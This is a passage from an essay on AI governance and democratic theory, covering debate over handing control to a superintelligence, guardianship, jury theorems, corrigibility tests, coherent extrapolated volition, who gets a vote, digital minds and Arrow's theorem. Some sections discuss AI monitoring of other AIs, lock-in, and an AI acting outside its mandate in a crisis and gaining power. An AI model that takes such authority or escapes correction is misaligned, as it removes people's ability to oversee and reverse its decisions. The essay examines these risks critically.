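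Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's public record and doubts that the slide, from a 2023 presentation, had full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the estimate, so it is probably best read as a well-placed newcomer's impression.

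Amodei's distinction is useful whatever he privately believes. Opening the dam's gates in a storm is a task if the region has already decided that saving lives comes first and can take the job back from the AI. If the AI also decides how many houses it is acceptable to flood for a good harvest, it is governing. But automating one task after another could also leave AI governing. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then lose control without anyone having proposed handing it over.

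Mowshowitz thinks the critics have no better plan. Apart from not building superintelligence at all, he considers every alternative he knows of either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and keep the untrustworthy ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz admires the proposal but points out that it needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. OpenAI's proposed capability limits are one attempt at something similar.

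If Mowshowitz is right, anyone who builds a superintelligence has in practice chosen to hand it control over everyone. That makes the decision to build one more important, but it doesn't give the AI a right to rule, even if people can't stop it.

### Rule by those who know best

Plato wanted philosophers to govern because they understood what was good for the city. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this guardianship, meaning rule by those who know best, without control by the people ruled. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl argued that guardians would need to know which ends are good and how to reach them, and to keep wanting the public good after gaining power. He thought these demands practically impossible to meet.

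Dahl was writing about human guardians. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligence might have the knowledge Dahl thought no human could have, which would remove about half of the objection.

Doubts about the AI's motives are harder to remove. An AI's record with dams is good evidence that it can predict floods, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave once nobody could switch it off. No test can fully reproduce that situation, because the people running a test can normally still end it. Dahl also distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control. A patient who follows a doctor's orders can still get a second opinion or go home. But a complete handover to an AI might be a case of lock-in, a choice that nobody can later undo, even if people turned out to be wrong about the AI's motives.

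If, as Alexander supposes, we somehow know that the AI is both wiser than us and benevolent, most of Dahl's case no longer applies. His remaining argument is that people develop their abilities by governing themselves, a belief he shared with John Stuart Mill. A wise guardian would presumably know this too, and might leave people plenty to do.

### Could the crowd be wiser than the machine?

Some defenders of democracy reply that large groups make better decisions than any individual. Their classic argument is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows.

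Adding voters can improve a majority's accuracy only slowly when each voter is just slightly better than a coin flip. If 1,001 voters are each right 51% of the time, about 510.5 vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 15.8. A correct majority needs 501, which is only about 0.6 standard deviations below that average, so the majority is right about 74% of the time. An AI that was right 95% of the time would be much more accurate.

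Combining the AI's judgment with the voters' would hardly help. If the AI's errors were independent of the voters', the most accurate rule would let the voters overrule the AI only when the majority against it was at least 75 votes, and it would be right about 95.1% of the time.

Adding voters doesn't make a real electorate infallible, mainly because voters read the same news and make the same mistakes. If each voter had a 51% chance of being right and erred independently, a majority of 10,001 voters would be right about 98% of the time, and a majority of millions almost always. But suppose the share of voters who get a question right averages 51% and varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The majority will then be right on only about 58% of questions, however many people vote.

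The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that people who deliberate together can outperform individual experts, however capable, and that this depends more on the group's diversity than on its size. Rost replies that her argument assumes a group of human minds, and that nobody has shown whether such a group would also outperform a very different and much more capable mind. Residents know things about their own lives that an AI might not, but it could ask them.

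A superintelligence would therefore probably beat the voters on factual questions, such as whether a dam will hold, so the case for letting humans decide has to rest on something else. One possibility is that the voters are choosing between values. If people on the plain want bigger harvests and people in the valley want dry houses, there may be no correct answer for the AI to know. But some philosophers think moral questions do have correct answers. If they are right, a superintelligence might be better at those too, and the remaining arguments for letting humans decide would be about equality and self-rule.

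### Objections to a perfect ruler

Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that people have a right to command because they know best. A dietician may know exactly what you should eat and still have no right to make you eat it. The same objection applies to letting an AI decide, even if it really is wiser.

But a mistake in running a dam, unlike one in a kitchen, can kill other people. Estlund describes a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders a passenger to help the injured. Refusing would be wrong, and he thinks the passenger is therefore bound by her instructions even without having agreed to them. If it were equally wrong to refuse a wise AI, the AI might acquire authority in the same way. That seems plausible during a storm, but much less so for permanent rule over a whole society, because people have reasonable grounds for refusing that, such as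 disagreement about what counts as wisdom.

Raz's account of authority, the one with the captain and the harbour pilot, gives the strongest support for letting the AI decide. People downstream have good reason to stay alive, and on this account, if they would do so more reliably by following the AI's flood warnings, it has authority over them in that matter. But that authority can hold for one person and one kind of decision without holding for others, and it doesn't extend to matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. Many people, for example, would rather choose their own spouse than have an expert do it, even if the expert would choose better.

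Rost adds that Raz's account works only while people can judge the authority's record for themselves. If an AI had run every dam for fifty years, there would be no comparable group of engineers to measure it against. It might also have influenced which statistics people collected. Even a wise AI could have this problem, because people would need a way to know that it was still serving their reasons.

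It would also be hard for an AI to treat people as equals publicly, which is what Christiano values in democracy. The AI might weigh every resident's interests equally, but a flooded household that couldn't follow the AI's reasoning would have to trust that it had. With a vote, the household can at least see that its ballot counted as much as anyone else's.

A good argument for letting the AI decide is that no human would then rule over any other, as some do under most governments. People who object mainly to being ranked below their neighbours might prefer rule by an AI. The argument is weaker if a company or a state chose the AI's goals, because a few people would then rule everyone else through it. It is stronger if everyone helped choose the goals, but humans would then have made the most important decision themselves.

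Philip Pettit's objection applies even to a ruler that is wise, kind and perfectly fair. Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, defines freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with a gentle master is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave could not stop him. A superintelligence could likewise dominate people without ever harming them.

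Pettit would object to an AI's power over people even if its benevolence could never change, because they still wouldn't control that power. But domination is only one evil among others, and someone whose child would die in a flood under human management could reasonably prefer a benevolent master. So Pettit gives a strong reason against a handover, but he doesn't show that avoiding domination is worth any number of lives. Whether it is worth the lives lost depends on how many more an AI could save with final authority than by giving advice.

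### Six tests for a limited handover

Perhaps people could hand over a small part of government to an AI and keep the power to take it back. Rost examines an arrangement in which the AI would have authority over one defined area, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Human institutions would keep everything else, could suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and would have to renew it periodically. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

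The arrangement would have to pass six tests, each of which Rost first illustrates with an existing institution:

| Test | Existing institution | What Rost finds there | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy:** can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Partial failure, because the method was secret | Structural failure that needs new theory |
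| **Accountability:** must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Central banks | Largely met | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| **Corrigibility:** can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Met while social pressure and time limits held | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| **Non-domination:** can people effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | Many checks, but some domination remains | Structural failure that needs new theory |
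| **Subsidiarity:** does it act only where lower levels can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | A review that the Commission can override | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| **Resilience:** can everything else cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | More safeguards, but weak enforcement | Structural failure that better design might fix |

By a structural failure, Rost means one that comes from the gap in ability itself and would persist however engineers built the system.

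Central bankers are experts with real power, but other people can still hold them to account. Central banks publish minutes of their meetings, their leaders testify before legislatures, and politicians can eventually replace those leaders. If the minutes are vague, the testimony and appointments still provide some control. All three checks depend on legislators being able to tell, with help from their own economists, whether the bank is doing its job. A legislature might be unable to follow a superintelligence's explanations, evaluate its testimony or enforce a sanction against it, in which case all three checks would fail together.

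Courts have faced a milder version of the legitimacy problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its developer kept the method secret. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS if they were warned about its limits, but not to let it determine a sentence. This arrangement depends on judges being able to form their own opinion.

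COMPAS was hard to assess because a company hid a fairly simple calculation. A superintelligence might be hard to assess even if people could inspect everything it did, because no human could follow the steps. Rost thinks existing theories of legitimacy don't solve this problem. Rawls, for example, wanted rulers to justify their power with reasons that all citizens could assess, and he assumed citizens could understand those reasons.

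Non-domination needs new theory for a similar reason. When an agency dominates people, republican theorists recommend restricting its mandate or replacing its officials. Neither remedy addresses the cause if an AI dominates people through its superior ability.

Better design might fix the two more familiar failures, which are the growth of a limited mandate and reliance on a single system. Rost describes three ways in which a mandate could grow. Legislatures might vote to give the AI more work because it is doing well. In a crisis, the AI might act outside its mandate and receive approval afterwards because the action succeeded. The mandate's boundaries might also be vague from the start, since an AI that manages a dam has good reason to consider what farmers plant. A constitution that is hard to amend would address the first problem, crisis rules agreed in advance would address the second,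 and an independent body to settle boundary disputes would address the third. Several AIs that check one another could reduce the danger of relying on a single system.

Rost considers the complaint that the result is rigged, since the tests come from democratic theory and the AI was never likely to pass them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that the tests can tell better human institutions from worse ones, but it doesn't entirely answer someone who rejects the democratic assumptions.

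Rost may also be too pessimistic about whether people could understand an AI's reasoning. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, someone who could never find the two prime factors of a very large number can confirm them by multiplying them on a calculator. An AI might defend many of its factual claims this way, and Rost accepts that if people could learn to follow its reasoning, the legitimacy failure would no longer be structural. But no such check exists for value judgments, such as the claim that a larger harvest is worth a flooded village.

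### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a middle position between a superintelligence that imposes its own idea of the good and one that obeys what people say they want. The superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would then act where these hypothetical wishes agreed.

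Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and gives him box A follows his instruction but defeats his purpose. Similarly, suppose a region's residents vote to raise the level of a reservoir without knowing that the clay under the dam is weak. Nearly all of them would object if they knew, so the AI would leave the water level unchanged.

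This approach has advantages over both obedience and guardianship. The AI gets its values from people, but their factual mistakes don't have to be fatal. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to do less where its predictions are uncertain or people's wishes conflict, and to require less agreement to stop an action than to start one.

Improved wishes may still conflict. The people of the plain and the valley could learn every relevant fact and still want different amounts of rain. What they want could also depend on the order in which they learned things. Someone who studied farm economics and then spent a year with a valley family might end up with different values from someone who did the same things in reverse. If the AI chooses the order, it has some power over the result. Yudkowsky would have the AI hold back when people disagree, but in a shared environment holding back also has winners and losers,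 since the people who like the present rainfall get what they want.

Even if the wishes did agree, nobody would have consented to anything. Simmons's objection to Kant applies here too, since the agreement of a better-informed version of you is not your own. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to know people's "real" selves can use that claim to ignore what people actually say. If a resident voted for more water and then heard that her wiser self had voted against it, she couldn't check whether that was true. Yudkowsky's proposal also must specify whose wishes the AI should include, which can't be settled by extrapolating wishes.

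The method could also work as intended and still produce a horrible answer. Yudkowsky considered adding a last judge, a person who could review the predicted outcome and veto it. That might prevent a catastrophe, but it would give one person the final say over everyone's future.

A less ambitious version keeps most of the benefit. The AI could predict what residents would want if they knew about the clay, tell them about it, show them the survey of the ground and let them vote again. If most of them didn't change their minds as predicted, either the prediction was wrong or they had reasons the AI had missed, and residents would find this out before it acted. They wouldn't have time for a second vote during a storm, so they would need to agree on the rules for the dam's gates before the rain starts.

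## Who is entitled to a say?

If no company, single government or AI has the right to decide for everyone, the people who will live with the result could decide together. But someone has to work out who those people are. The region can't vote on its weather until it has settled who has standing, meaning whose views or interests count in the decision.

### Voting on who can vote

Suppose the river that floods the valley also floods a town downstream in another country, and the townspeople ask to vote on the rainfall. If only the region's residents vote on this request, they may well refuse, since most of the new voters would want less rain. If the townspeople vote on it too, they already have part of what they asked for. Holding an earlier vote on who takes part in this one would raise the same problem.

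Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius describes it as the question of who may take part in which decisions, and quotes Dahl's complaint that the great political philosophers almost totally neglected it. Real democracies started with an electorate that had not itself been chosen by a vote. Men refused for a long time to let women vote, and Baum (2020) notes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

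One response is to accept the communities history has produced and ask only that each govern itself democratically. In *Democratically Binding*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (2011) thinks this leads to absurd results. If who belongs has no bearing on how democratic a country is, then a country where one person in a thousand can vote is as democratic as one where every adult can. Democracy therefore needs a principle for choosing voters that doesn't itself depend on a vote.

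### Affected people, subjects and citizens

There are three main candidates. The first gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects, an idea that goes back to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". The second gives a say to everyone who is subject to the decision, which usually means everyone who must obey the resulting law. The third leaves the decision to the citizens of existing states. They disagree about several of the people whom a weather-setting AI might concern:

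| Person | Affected interests | Subjection | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer on the plain, a citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A foreigner who has long lived in the coastal city | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| A household in the flooded town across the border | Yes | Only if rain counts as a kind of command | No |
| A citizen who emigrated decades ago | Barely | Mostly no | Often yes |

Citizenship is the easiest principle to apply, because states already keep lists of their citizens. Goodin argues in his chapter in Fung and Gray's *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024) that it also used to be a fairly good one, because neighbours generally dealt with one another most often, most deeply and over the widest range of matters. In a country as closed as Japan was before the American fleet arrived in 1853, the neighbours, the people affected by the laws and the people who had to obey them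 were nearly the same people. Trade, war and pollution now connect people who live far apart, so where people live is a much poorer guide to whose decisions affect them, and an AI that could move rain between countries would make it poorer still.

One argument for giving a say to those subject to a decision, rather than to everyone affected by it, is that laws command people and threaten them with penalties, which seems to need more justification than merely affecting them. But a weather AI might not command anyone. The region's residents have to obey the law that protects the machine, while the town across the border gets the water without having to obey anything. One could reply that inescapable rain is as coercive as a law, but if being "subject" includes that, it becomes hard to distinguish from being affected.

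Subjection would not keep the electorate small either. Goodin points out that most states claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for certain acts, such as counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism. Everyone in the world is therefore subject to at least some of those states' laws.

### Why the electorate keeps growing

The affected-interests principle is also circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who votes. The town floods if the region adds rain but is unaffected if the region leaves the weather alone. The region would therefore have to know the result of the vote before it could decide whether the town should take part.

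In a 2007 article, Goodin avoided the circularity by including everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". An AI that can make a region wetter can presumably also make it drier, or push storms towards another continent, so people it never affects would also be entitled to a say. Taken seriously, the principle gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Goodin accepts this as an ideal, but grants that it may be politically impossible and, given how little people care about strangers, perhaps even undesirable in the world as it is.

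He adds that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and make no difference. But random votes cancel out only on average. Suppose 1,000 affected people divide 600 to 400, and a million unaffected people vote by tossing coins. The coin-tossers will typically favour one side by about 1,000 votes, far more than the 200-vote majority among the affected people. The side that most of the affected people support would win only about 58% of the time.

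The principle of affected interests holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Dahl called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but its implications troubled him. As Goodin recounts in a paper in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), a friend in Latin America told Dahl, half-seriously, that people in his country should be allowed to vote in US elections because they also had to live with the results. Dahl warned his readers not to dismiss the joke as absurd.

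There are several ways to limit the principle. Another contributor to Fung and Gray's collection would count mainly effects on people's fundamental interests, such as food, shelter, education and security. Someone who can't get a cinema ticket because the film is popular would have no claim to a say. The same contributor notes that people can have a say through public argument, protest, legal action and representation by advocacy groups, as well as by voting. The flooded town might have a right to sue the region but not to vote in it.

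*Defining the demos* goes further and rejects the principle. On this view, democracy is about people acting together, so outsiders need protection from what a group does to them rather than membership of the group. The region could vote by itself but would have no right to flood the town. This works well for a factory that can stop polluting, but less well for a climate, where every setting is worse for somebody. If the region can avoid drought only by taking rain that would otherwise have watered a neighbour's fields, somebody has to decide whose loss of rain counts as harm, and the neighbour would have good reason to want a part in that decision.

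Goodin's practical proposal, which is more modest than his ideal, would leave local matters to local voters and create a higher tier of government with limited powers to deal only with effects that cross borders. Everyone in a river's basin would vote on the river, and everyone on Earth would vote on the planet's temperature. This seems the most workable version of the affected-interests principle, although it needs institutions that mostly don't exist.

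### Votes in proportion to stakes

People can be affected a little or a lot, but they normally get one vote or none. Suppose an AI could shift a belt of rain so that a million people on the mainland each gained 1 unit of well-being, while a thousand islanders each lost 2,000 units because their wells ran dry. With one vote each, the mainlanders would win by 1,000,000 to 1,000, even though the islanders' total loss would be twice the mainlanders' total gain.

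*Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. If each unit gained or lost counted as a vote, the islanders would win by 2,000,000 to 1,000,000.

Giving people a say in proportion to their stake in a decision fits familiar practices. When everybody has about the same at stake, as in most national elections, it amounts to one person, one vote. When only one person has a stake, as in what she believes, she alone decides, which is roughly what individual rights protect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also point out that every election so far has weighted people unequally, since citizens get one vote and everyone else gets none.

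A short theorem supports the proposal. Let *I*(*x*) be how well a person's life goes under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that reflects how much priority worse-off people should have. In a choice between *x* and *y*, each person gets a voting weight equal to the size of the difference between *f*(*I*(*x*)) and *f*(*I*(*y*)). If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the higher total of *f*(*I*) wins. This is because the votes for an option add up to its supporters' total gain in *f*(*I*), and the votes against it add up to its opponents' total loss, so it wins exactly when the gain is larger.

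Whoever chooses *f* may also be choosing who wins. Suppose the islanders would lose only 900 units each. If *f* left the numbers as they are, the mainland would win by 1,000,000 to 900,000. Now suppose that mainlanders start with 10,000 units each and islanders with 1,000, and that *f* is the square root, which gives more weight to a unit lost by someone who has little. The mainland would then have about 5,000 votes and the islanders about 21,600.

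Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, support voting weights in proportion to stakes but object to building priority for the worse-off into the formula. Their objection is fair, because people disagree about how much priority the worse-off should have, and fixing an amount in the formula settles that disagreement without asking them. Angell and Huseby also claim that someone whom a decision barely affects could outweigh someone whose life plans depend on it, simply by being slightly worse off. That seems to misread the theorem, in which a person's weight comes from the difference the decision makes to them.

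Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that even someone who could measure stakes this well might not know the right answer and could still need a vote, because we can know how large a person's stake is without knowing which option they prefer. Officials might see that the islanders depend on the rain but not whether they would rather keep it or take generous compensation and move.

### Who measures the stakes?

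Asking people how much they have at stake would be a poor way to find out. If each mainlander claimed to gain 3 units instead of 1, the mainland would have 3,000,000 votes and would win. The islanders could respond by claiming to lose 4,000 units each, and the two sides would end up competing to exaggerate. Goodin expects people to misrepresent their stakes like this, and thinks nobody should hand out extra votes without an independent way of checking their claims.

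One remedy is to give everyone the same number of points each year to divide among all the issues they vote on. Anyone who exaggerates how much they care about rainfall then has fewer points left for schools or taxes. But this wouldn't protect the islanders. With 100 points each, they would have 100,000 in total, and the mainlanders could outvote them by using slightly more than a tenth of a point each.

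Goodin would rather keep one vote per person and let the same body decide many different matters, hoping that people with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. He admits that this might not work for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. A body that only set the climate would have the same problem.

Officials could instead estimate the stakes by asking how deep the water would be or how many people would lose their homes. They would have to avoid measuring everything in money, since a billionaire with a threatened factory could lose more money than a whole fishing village. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to measure human flourishing, and Angell and Huseby argue that a few poor people who stand to lose a place essential to their way of life may have a stronger interest than the billionaire. They also recognise that collecting the necessary information could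 intrude on people's privacy. Deciding whose stakes are largest would also make the officials very powerful, and if the superintelligence did the measuring, it would decide how many votes each person gets on its own conduct.

Rough categories would be harder to abuse than exact scores. The region could give ten votes to anyone who might lose their home or drinking water, and let a court settle disputes. But the islanders would then have only 10,000 votes against a million, and they would need more than 1,000 votes each to win. For losses this severe, a rule that no vote may take away a community's drinking water is simpler and safer than any weighting system. Weighting is more useful for the many smaller conflicts that such a rule doesn't cover.

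### Choices an AI can't make for itself

Some designers hope to avoid these arguments by building an AI that learns society's values and acts on them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is one such proposal. Baum argues that society has no single set of values for an AI to find, because the result depends on how someone first decides whose values count (standing), how to identify those values (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

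A self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to go gives no say to the people who breathe its exhaust. Even a single passenger's views are hard to measure. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. The car could copy her driving or ask her how she thinks she should drive, and either result could be taken as her real view.

The way a climate AI measures human preferences could determine whether it protects a coastline. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount the future, in which the rates ran from −6% to infinity, where the future counts for nothing. A harm of 1,000 units a century from now counts as about 370 today at a rate of 1% a year, and as about 8 at 5%. An AI that used the lower rate might protect the coast from flooding next century, while one that used the higher rate might not, and both could truthfully be described as following human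 preferences.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows what can happen when designers don't think about how to combine people's input. Tay learned from everyone who talked to it, and people could talk to it as often as they liked, so a small and persistent group taught it obscenities that many other people didn't want. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better.

An AI can't settle these matters by consulting society, because it would first need to know whom to consult and how to count their answers. Designers therefore make ethical decisions even when they try to avoid them. Baum concludes that fairness provides only weak support for making an AI follow society's values, since designers still impose some of their own views.

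This may be a little too harsh. Somebody has to make the three choices before the AI starts, but that could be a parliament or an international conference acting in public rather than the designers. The first group of voters could also admit others later, as male voters eventually admitted women.

Other approaches to AI ethics face the same problem, and Baum doesn't claim otherwise. An AI that maximises total welfare, for example, needs a rule for whose welfare to include. If it leaves out future people, it may drain the region's groundwater just as quickly as an AI that obeys the present voters. Baum thinks choices like this can matter more than whether the AI follows society's values.

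### Counting people who can't vote

Having one's interests counted is different from having a vote. A baby in the valley could drown in a flood, so her interests should count, but she can't compare two rainfall targets. Brighouse and Fleurbaey base their proposal on the broader principle that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. People should represent themselves where they can, and trustees should represent those who can't. Bostrom and colleagues likewise want the governance of superintelligence to be considerate to "beings of all kinds" whose interests it may affect, which doesn't require giving each of them a vote.

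About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks excluding them may not matter much as long as their parents can vote, because parents usually care deeply about their children's future. Some philosophers would give parents extra votes to cast for their children. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would rather spread those votes over the whole electorate, because parents know their child's immediate needs but have no special insight into children's long-term political interests. But if every adult's vote grows by the same proportion, every result stays the same, and children still depend entirely on the conscience of the voters.

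Future generations have even less protection, and guardians would have trouble representing them. Goodin asks how much anyone can care about descendants born 300 years from now. If a generation lasts 30 years and everyone has two children, you will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, and each of them will have 1,023 other ancestors as closely related to them as you are. (Goodin's figure of 256 is right for eight generations.) Hardly anyone will feel personally responsible for so many strangers, or know what they will want.

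Letting guardians vote on behalf of future people is also dangerous, because future people could far outnumber us. If 100 billion of them would live under the climate we choose, their guardians would hold about 93% of the votes, and whoever appointed the guardians would in effect rule everyone now alive.

In Bowman's collection, Arrhenius supposes that each future person has a guardian angel who always votes in that person's interest. He finds that some versions of the affected-interests principle then lead to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. It would rank two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit of welfare each, above ten billion people who flourish at 100 units each. Many people would see this as a reason not to treat everyone who might ever exist as a voter.

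Goodin prefers to protect distant generations through legal duties, with a commissioner who can complain when a government breaks them. A living majority could still ignore the commissioner or abolish the office. Goodin argues that this would be undemocratic, because the people it harmed had a claim to be counted. That gives campaigners a good argument, though nobody could force the majority to listen. Later voters would also need the power to change what they inherit, at least where the earlier choice is reversible.

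Animals may suffer from a flood but can't vote on it. Baum warns that farm robots that learned their values only from humans could continue the abuse of livestock, or make it worse if the callousness of managers replaced the sympathy of farmhands. An AI could also try to learn from the animals by observing their behaviour or scanning their brains, but its designers don't know what it is like to be a cow and would have to make sweeping assumptions. Giving each creature one vote would make little sense if even bacteria were entitled to a say. A legal duty to limit suffering, which someone could go to court to enforce on the animals' behalf, would take their interests into account without requiring anyone to know their opinions.

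### Voters who can copy themselves

Digital minds are a harder case because they might be able to use a vote. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) applies the term to AI systems with traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, which make them natural candidates for moral consideration, though not necessarily for a vote. In Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that an AI could belong to an electorate only if it met standards for agency and for having interests of its own that others can harm. They are uncertain whether any AI ever will.

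If every copy of a digital mind had a vote, whoever could pay for enough computers could create a majority. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. A single mind that doubled its numbers every day would outnumber humanity after 33 days.

Weighting votes by stakes would probably make this worse. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. Switching off such a mind for a year might deprive it of thousands of years of experience, so it could claim a much larger stake than any human. They warn that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting those interests naively could be disastrous for humanity.

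Shulman and Bostrom recommend reforming our norms and institutions, and planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that it would not always be appropriate to apply current human norms to them. One person, one vote is an obvious candidate for revision, but each way of revising it has a cost:

- A government could limit how many minds anybody may create. This would protect human voters, but it would restrict reproduction in a way that few humans would accept for themselves, and a single country that refused to cooperate could produce a majority in a worldwide vote.
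- All the copies of a mind could share one vote, so that copying gained nothing. But copies that have lived apart for ten years may be different people by then, and each of a thousand would have only a thousandth of a vote. A manufacturer could also get around the rule by making every mind slightly different.
- Humans could keep a fixed share of the votes, such as half, however many digital minds there were. Each digital mind might then count for far less than a human with the same abilities and the same interests at stake.
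- Developers could avoid building AIs that would deserve standing, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy recommends. Baum objects that this could mean giving up some of the most capable and useful systems. Developers might also build such an AI without realising it.

Refusing digital minds a vote would be simpler, but Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to deny them one just because they would win. He compares it to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority. The comparison is weaker if somebody made the minds in order to win an election, but the minds wouldn't be to blame for that.

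The best place to start is probably a limit on creating digital minds, together with laws against mistreating any that exist. People could relax the limit later if they found a fair way to share power. Taking votes away from billions of digital minds would be much harder, because by then they would be the majority in any vote on the question.

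## Can conflicting preferences be combined into one consistent decision?

Even if everybody agreed on who gets a vote, somebody would still have to choose one climate based on millions of different wishes. Social choice theory studies this problem. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes or judgments, into collective outputs. The field's most famous results prove that no procedure can meet certain sets of reasonable demands all at once.

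### An AI as a way of counting votes

A social choice function takes everybody's preferences over some options and returns one option. Bachmann and colleagues propose treating an AI as such a function, *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*, where *X* is the situation the AI faces, each *P* is what one stakeholder says they want, and *Y* is what the AI does. For the weather AI, *X* might be this year's forecast and *Y* a setting for temperature and rainfall. The company that runs the AI isn't one of the *n* stakeholders, because it has the much greater power of choosing *f*.

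With this definition, people can test an AI without understanding how it works inside. They could give it the same forecast twice, with and without the valley's stated preferences, and see whether the valley does worse by taking part. Bachmann and colleagues would count how often that happens. But an AI could pass some tests, such as one for equal treatment, by ignoring everybody. Bachmann and colleagues note that many current systems do ignore the people they affect, or have no means of taking their views into account.

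AI systems that learn from people's ratings already combine preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to give each answer a score that predicts those comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and a program free to give any answer any score, this method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. In practice, the program has to score answers by a limited set of features, and it can then rank an answer below one that everyone likes less.

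### Three regions and three climates

Suppose three regions share a climate that an AI controls, and each has one vote. The AI can cool the climate, keep it as it is or warm it. Region A has hot cities, so it wants cooling most and warming least. Region B has built its farms around today's climate, so it wants no change, but it could adapt to warming more easily than to cooling. Region C has ice storms because its winters hover around freezing. It would like warmer winters best, but it would also prefer colder winters to no change, because they would bring snow instead of ice.

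| Region | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cool | Keep | Warm |
| B | Keep | Warm | Cool |
| C | Warm | Cool | Keep |

Cool beats keep by two votes to one, because A and C prefer it. Keep beats warm two to one, with the votes of A and B, and warm beats cool two to one, with the votes of B and C. Whichever climate the AI chooses, two of the three regions would prefer the same alternative. Each region's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

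If the regions vote on two climates first and then put the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines the result, so an official who controls only that order can choose the climate. Starting with cool against keep leads to warm, keep against warm leads to cool, and warm against cool leads to keep.

Cycles needn't be common. If each region were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6%, would produce a cycle. Real preferences aren't random, and neighbours often want similar things. But cycles become more likely as the number of options grows, and a superintelligence could offer many possible climates.

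### What Arrow proved

A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, found a way to examine all possible rules at once. He listed what a good rule should do and asked which rules do it. Arrow was looking for a rule that turns everybody's rankings into one ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions, which in plain words are:

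- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers cool to keep, society ranks cool above keep.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how society ranks cool against keep depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where anyone puts warm.
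- **Non-dictatorship:** there is nobody whose preferences society must always follow, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more options. Majority voting meets the last three conditions, but it sometimes produces a cycle if people can rank the options however they like.

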